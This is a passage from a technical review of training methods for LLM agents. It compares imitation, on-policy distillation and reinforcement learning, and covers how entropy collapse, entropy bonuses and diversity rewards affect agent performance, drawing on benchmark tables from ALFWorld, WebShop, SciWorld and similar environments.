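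Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments with all three models tested. The out-of-distribution tests used unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld, the out-of-distribution questions in SearchQA, and tool-use tasks from a benchmark called BFCLv3 with missing functions, missing arguments or very long contexts:

| Test and model | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
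| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.1 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
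| SearchQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The tool-use rows show the worst results for imitation training. It raised the Qwen model's score on ordinary BFCLv3 tasks from 10.6 to 26.7, but almost none of that gain remained on the altered tasks. Early experience recovered only a little of the lost gain. The SearchQA rows are weaker evidence about robustness, because all three imitation-trained models scored higher on these questions than on the ordinary ones.

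A control experiment suggests that the outcomes of alternative actions matter more than the extra text. Training Llama 3.1 8B on explanations written without trying any alternatives lowered its ordinary WebShop score from 47.3 to 25.0, whereas self-reflection raised it to 58.2.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not measure whether their agents' actions became more varied, and self-reflection could make them less so. If two actions both work, the model still has to explain why the expert's choice is better. They noticed that larger sets of alternatives sometimes included other actions that led to success, and self-reflection worked best with only two to four alternatives. World modelling avoids this problem because it doesn't rank actions, and it kept improving as the agent tried more of them. Both methods go only one step away from the expert's situations, so the agent gets little practice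 at recovering from a long series of its own mistakes.

### A score for every token

*On-policy distillation* keeps the learner in control for the whole run and has a teacher grade each token it writes. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes in *On-Policy Distillation*, the penalty for token $x_t$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the learner and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the learner gave a token a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is 2.48. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the penalty is −0.41, which acts as a small reward. Averaged over the learner's choices, the penalty is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

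This feedback is much more detailed than GRPO's, which is one score for a whole run. It can also take less compute than RL. In figures from Qwen3's developers, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, 17,920 GPU hours of RL raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 percent, while 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 percent. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 describe similar methods.

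This training requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, add that the teacher's reasoning must be compatible with the learner's and that the teacher must have something new to teach it.

The teacher also grades each token given what the learner has already written. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a learner counted ice cubes in a frying pan as if they would not melt. The teacher penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

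In agents, this can make the teacher's advice less useful. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, separated the history before an action from the text of the action itself. The teacher was a frozen copy of the learner with extra guidance about the task, and in every arrangement the learner trained to match its token probabilities. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rate on one attempt and then within three, in percent:

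| History produced by | Current action written by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | No training | 37.2 / 48.2 | 6.6 / 9.4 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 69.7 / 77.4 | 70.2 / 78.0 |
| Learner | Teacher | 71.7 / 79.9 | 73.3 / 83.2 |
| Teacher | Learner | 69.3 / 75.5 | 69.1 / 79.2 |
| Learner | Learner | 60.8 / 67.9 | 58.9 / 66.8 |

The best arrangement is essentially DAgger, in which the teacher writes the actions that follow the learner's own history, and the worst is fully on-policy distillation. Across three models and four environments, the DAgger-like arrangement had the highest success rate within three attempts in all 12 cases, and the highest on a single attempt in ten of them.

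More than 80 percent of the learner's histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the teacher's, so the learner's histories gave far more chances to demonstrate a correction. But when the teacher had to continue an action that the 8-billion-parameter learner had half written, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80 to 56 percent. Fully on-policy data was still useful as a small part of a mixture, especially late in training.

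### Forgetting and variety

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether training a model on text it writes itself (on-policy data) protects its older skills, which is often why developers choose such data. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter learner, separately varying the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whether the learner or the teacher had written the text.

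This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. But in Piskorz and colleagues' experiment, the learner always copies the teacher's probabilities, and its own text only determines where it does so. Training on its own text did help the learner with harder versions of an arithmetic task, although the advantage did not reliably last through later RL. These results come from single answers, not long runs in which an early mistake changes every later situation.

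On-policy distillation usually reduces variety, mainly because it uses reverse KL. Thinking Machines Lab calls the method "mode seeking". *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separated the effects of text source and KL direction by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with all four combinations of the two. Forward KL raised the model's token entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Using the learner's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of KL direction.

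They also prove that when training with forward KL has converged,

$$H(\pi_\theta) = H(\pi_T) + D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

on average over the training data, where $H$ is entropy. A learner that can't fully match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. In ordinary SFT, the data take the teacher's place, and the learner's entropy equals its training loss, so both approach zero if it memorises a single label for every situation.

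A developer can train on the learner's own situations without using reverse KL, because the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices. Gao and colleagues used forward KL for their main results. Two extra attempts added an average of 9.3 points after training on the learner's histories with the teacher's actions, compared with 7.6 points after training on the teacher's runs alone. The larger gain suggests slightly more variety between attempts, though nobody counted the different commands. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) keeps reverse KL but adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain.

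The risk of collapse is greatest when the teacher is a copy of the learner that changes with it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, illustrate this with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earn a reward. The teacher is given one of the learner's correct answers and favours actions close to it. The group that the learner chooses slightly more often at first supplies more of these examples, so the learner chooses it more and more until the other group disappears. A KL penalty towards the original policy did not prevent the collapse, whereas GRPO with such a penalty kept both groups. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy also collapsed when the teacher changed at every step, but not when it followed the learner slowly.

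## Do rewards for exploration prevent collapse?

RL can narrow a policy even without imitation, because an action the policy favours early can displace others that are just as good. In the bandit experiments, for example, RL on payouts made the larger agent greedier. Developers often respond by adding a reward for variety.

### How RL uses up entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, applied RL directly to 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics and programming problems, token entropy fell almost to zero as scores rose. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The two quantities followed a simple curve:

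$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the score on validation problems, $H$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The highest possible score is $b - a$, reached when the entropy is zero. If $a$ were 0.1 and $b$ were 0.5, the score would rise from 0.23 at an entropy of 1 nat to 0.34 at 0.5 nats, and its maximum would be 0.40.

A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted Qwen2.5 models' mathematics scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points. Using a different RL algorithm did not change the curve. Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns, so the curve may not be universal.

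They also explain why entropy falls. For a small update,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z(a)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta z(a)$ is the change in the score from which the model computes the probability of action $a$. Entropy falls when the update favours actions that are already likely. Consider again the agent that gives commands A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If A and B succeed, one policy-gradient step with a step size of 1 lowers the entropy from 1.85 to 1.79 bits. If only D succeeds, the same step raises it to 1.87. A pretrained model's favourite actions tend to be the ones that work, so entropy usually falls.

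Cui and colleagues targeted the few tokens with far higher covariance than the rest. Their Clip-Cov method leaves about two tokens in 10,000 out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8 on seven mathematics tests after GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 2 points.

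A model that learns the right answers also becomes more certain, so the curve does not prove that low entropy holds a model back. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy. Learning must therefore stall as entropy approaches zero, whether the policy is good or bad.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six RL methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Clip-Cov gave the smaller model the highest average accuracy of the six, with one of the lowest entropies. On the larger model, accuracy under Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400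 steps as answers ran into the length limit. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so accuracy might not have fallen in another run.

They also found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones, so part of the entropy that RL removes is uncertainty in failed attempts. But the trained models used a narrower range of correct solution methods than the original models did, which is the kind of loss critics worry about.

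Some of the entropy loss comes from the RL algorithm's settings. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy increased when PPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability was removed, and fell when the limit on lowering it was removed. The training before RL also affects entropy. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) found that models began GRPO with five to eight times as much entropy after on-policy distillation as after SFT.

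### The price of an entropy bonus

The traditional remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds the policy's entropy $H$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the reward. For a single choice, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\lambda}}$$

Suppose A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. Without a bonus, every split between A and B earns the full reward, including one that never uses B. With a bonus, an even split between A and B is best, but the policy also gives some probability to C:

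| Bonus weight | A | B | C | Chance of avoiding C in 50 such choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 | 99.9% |

A small weight does little harm here because each choice earns its own reward, but many agent tasks give a single reward at the end, while the bonus accumulates at every step. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 only if the agent never chooses C. With a weight of 0.05, the best policy under the combined objective almost always succeeds in 25-step runs, succeeds 43 percent of the time in 50-step runs and practically never succeeds in 100-step runs. As runs get longer, the number of ways to fail grows much faster than the number of ways to succeed, so the bonus for varied failures eventually outweighs the reward for success.

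Shen derives a similar result for language models. The bonus can cost up to

$$\lambda\,\bigl(T\log|V| - \log n\bigr)$$

in expected reward, where $T$ is the length of the answer, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $n$ is the number of optimal answers. This is an upper limit, so the actual cost may be much smaller. It does suggest why a bonus that works for games with a few hundred actions helps language models so little, since they choose among more than 100,000 tokens at every step. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only a handful were.

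Cui and colleagues had the same trouble. Entropy-bonus weights of 0.001 and below barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy. Shen counts entropy only among the model's most likely tokens and adjusts the weight automatically during training. On mathematics, this method beat the baselines and avoided encouraging the nonsense tokens that an entropy bonus had introduced into SFT.

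### Entropy that swings during agent training

An agent's entropy does not always decline smoothly during training. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied RL to Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld and SciWorld, without SFT on recorded runs. Tasks there can take more than 30 turns, and the only reward comes at the end. When they trained an agent with PPO in SciWorld, its entropy swung up and down while its reward hardly improved. They attribute this to the agent using the same network on every turn, so an update that encourages exploration early in a run also affects later turns.

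Their method, EPO, combines an entropy bonus with a penalty for sudden changes in entropy:

$$P = \bigl[\kappa_l \bar H - H\bigr]_+ + \bigl[H - \kappa_r \bar H\bigr]_+$$

Here $H$ is the entropy at one token, $\bar H$ is the average over all earlier training steps, $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the edges of an acceptable band, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. If the past average is 0.8, a band from 0.5 to 1.5 times that average runs from 0.4 to 1.2. Tokens with entropies of 0.1 and 1.5 then each have a penalty of 0.3. The penalty's weight is highest early in training.

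The table shows average success after training had settled, in percent, over three runs:

| Training | Familiar tasks, plain | Familiar tasks, EPO | Unfamiliar tasks, plain | Unfamiliar tasks, EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld, 7B, PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 | 39.1 | 96.2 |
| SciWorld, 7B, GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

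EPO helped most where ordinary training had gone badly. In SciWorld, switching from PPO to GRPO would have produced most of the 58-point gain. The smoothing mattered more than the bonus. With the bonus alone, PPO levelled off at 50 to 60 percent in SciWorld.

The successful SciWorld agent's entropy fell steadily from 1.2 to 0.3 as its reward rose, so it did not stay highly varied. Xu and colleagues did not count how many different commands or routes the agent used, so their results are better evidence that EPO stabilises training than that it preserves alternative actions.

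*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) gives another explanation for the swings. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld and WebShop. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required command format. It then rose sharply, gradually fell and rose again, often several times in one training run.

They trace the rises to how similar an agent's runs are. Successful and failed runs in the same environment have nearly the same internal representations in the network, so an update that makes a failed run less likely can also make a successful one less likely. The average log-probability of a group of runs changes in proportion to

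$$\sum_j A_j c_j$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of run $j$ and $c_j$ measures how strongly an update on that run affects the group. Suppose two successes have an advantage of 1 and a $c$ of 0.4, while two failures have an advantage of −1 and a $c$ of 0.6. The sum is −0.4, so the group as a whole becomes less likely, and probability shifts to other runs, including garbled ones. As the agent's runs become more varied, they interfere with one another less and the successful ones recover. The policy then concentrates on those successes, its runs become similar again and the cycle restarts.

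Li and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In one WebShop example, failed runs interfered with the others much more just before a rise in entropy than after it. The extra variety was also mostly harmful. When entropy was high, agents repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that were not on the page. If a run with these faults still succeeded, RL reinforced the faults too, so they could outlast the rise in entropy.

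Their remedy, SEAL, rewards no exploration at all. It trains a small classifier to tell from the network's internal representations whether a token belongs to a successful run, which pushes the representations of successes and failures apart. These are the success rates with GRPO, in percent:

| Model | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.6 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
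| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2 | 94.4 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1 | 95.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

SEAL also raised all eight success rates with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that adds comparisons between actions taken from the same situation. Chance could explain the small gains for the largest model, but not improvements in all 16 success rates. Reducing the bursts of entropy therefore improved these agents, whereas an entropy bonus would push entropy higher during a burst.

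### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

An agent's entropy can also look healthy while its reasoning becomes less useful. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*: the agent varies its reasoning from one attempt to the next, but draws on the same stock phrases whatever the task. They divide the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

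where $X$ is the input, $Z$ is the reasoning, $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety for a given input, and $I(X;Z)$ is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Imagine two agents that work in four kitchens equally often. One picks at random from the same eight stock notes in every kitchen. The other has two notes for each kitchen that fit only that kitchen:

| Agent | Variety within a kitchen | Mutual information | Total |
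| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight stock notes everywhere | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Two specific notes per kitchen | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The first agent looks more varied in any one kitchen, but its notes have nothing to do with the room.

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it. For each piece of reasoning, they compute how likely the model was to write it in response to each prompt in the training batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. With eight prompts, stock reasoning would match the right one only by chance, an eighth of the time. For a finer measure, they average the difference between each token's log-probability under its own prompt and its log-probability under the mixture of prompts.

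During Qwen2.5-3B's training, the share of correct matches fell well before the success rate did, while the variety within each input stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. This makes it a useful warning sign but not a reliable forecast. The measure also covers only the reasoning, so an agent could write stock phrases there and still choose the right command for each room.

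An entropy bonus can contribute to template collapse. When every attempt at a task receives about the same reward, the bonus and the KL penalty dominate the update, and they change the model in the same way whatever the input is. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the task gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the bonus and the penalty stayed constant.

They therefore train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. With PPO, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's best score from 12.9 to 28.9 percent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent in FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice. With GRPO, the Sokoban score rose by 9.0 points but the FrozenLake score fell by 3.0. The method also stopped helping in FrozenLake when the ice made movement at least 80 percent random, since differences in reward were then mostly due to luck.

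Wang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by sorting the prompts into quarters by reward variance and training a separate model on each quarter. Success and mutual information declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Changing the strength of the entropy bonus or the KL penalty altered entropy but seldom raised mutual information.

### Rewarding different routes

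A developer who wants an agent to know several routes can reward it for taking them. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, describe each run with a list of numbers, such as the share of the agent's moves that went to each location. A run's diversity credit is its average distance from the other runs in its group:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(z_i, z_j)$$

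where $z_i$ is the description of run $i$, $d$ is the distance between two descriptions and $G$ is the number of runs. Each run needs its own credit, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and would cancel a bonus that all the runs shared.

Suppose seven of eight runs visit the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, while the eighth goes to the toilet and then the cabinet. Fu and colleagues standardise the credits and multiply them by a weight of 0.3, which raises the unusual run's advantage by 0.79 and lowers each of the others by 0.11. The credit does not depend on whether a run succeeds. If the unusual run is the only one that fails, its group-level advantage of −2.65 still outweighs the credit. If all eight fail, the credit still raises the unusual run's advantage, which might help the agent find a solution or might only reinforce a different failure.

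Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld with GiGPO, with and without the credit, and measured variety only among successful runs:

| Training | Success | Variety of locations | Variety of action types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| With credit for different locations | 90.5% | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| With credit for different action types | 86.8% | 0.100 | 0.078 |

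The agents became more varied mainly in what they were given credit for varying, and they succeeded somewhat less often. Penalising repeated words as the agent wrote its answers, without further training, hardly changed the variety of locations. In a task to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight runs, while the agent with the location credit used three routes, one of them a step shorter. Both agents succeeded in every run.

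Fu and colleagues then tested whether the extra variety was useful. They chose 15 ALFWorld tasks where the agent could find a suitable object in either of two kinds of place, such as a countertop or a dining table, and ruled out each kind in turn. In one test, the instructions forbade the agent to visit those places, and a visit counted as a failure. In the other, the places were blocked, and the agent learned this only when it tried to use one. For these tests they raised the credit's weight to 0.5:

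| Test | Runs per agent | GiGPO | With location credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 120 | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Forbidden places | 240 | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Blocked places | 240 | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The credit improved robustness as well as the diversity score. The agent succeeded in 20 more runs when places were forbidden and 18 more when they were blocked. But these runs covered only 30 combinations of task and place, with eight attempts at each, so two or three combinations could account for the whole gain. Fu and colleagues also trained each agent only once, and another training run might give a different result.

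Luck in choosing a route probably doesn't explain the more varied agent's advantage. An agent that always goes to the countertop first will meet the obstacle when the countertop is blocked but not when the dining table is. One that chooses between them at random will also meet it about half the time. The advantage therefore probably came from how the more varied agent responded to a blocked place or an instruction to avoid one. Practice with several successful routes may have taught it what to do next.
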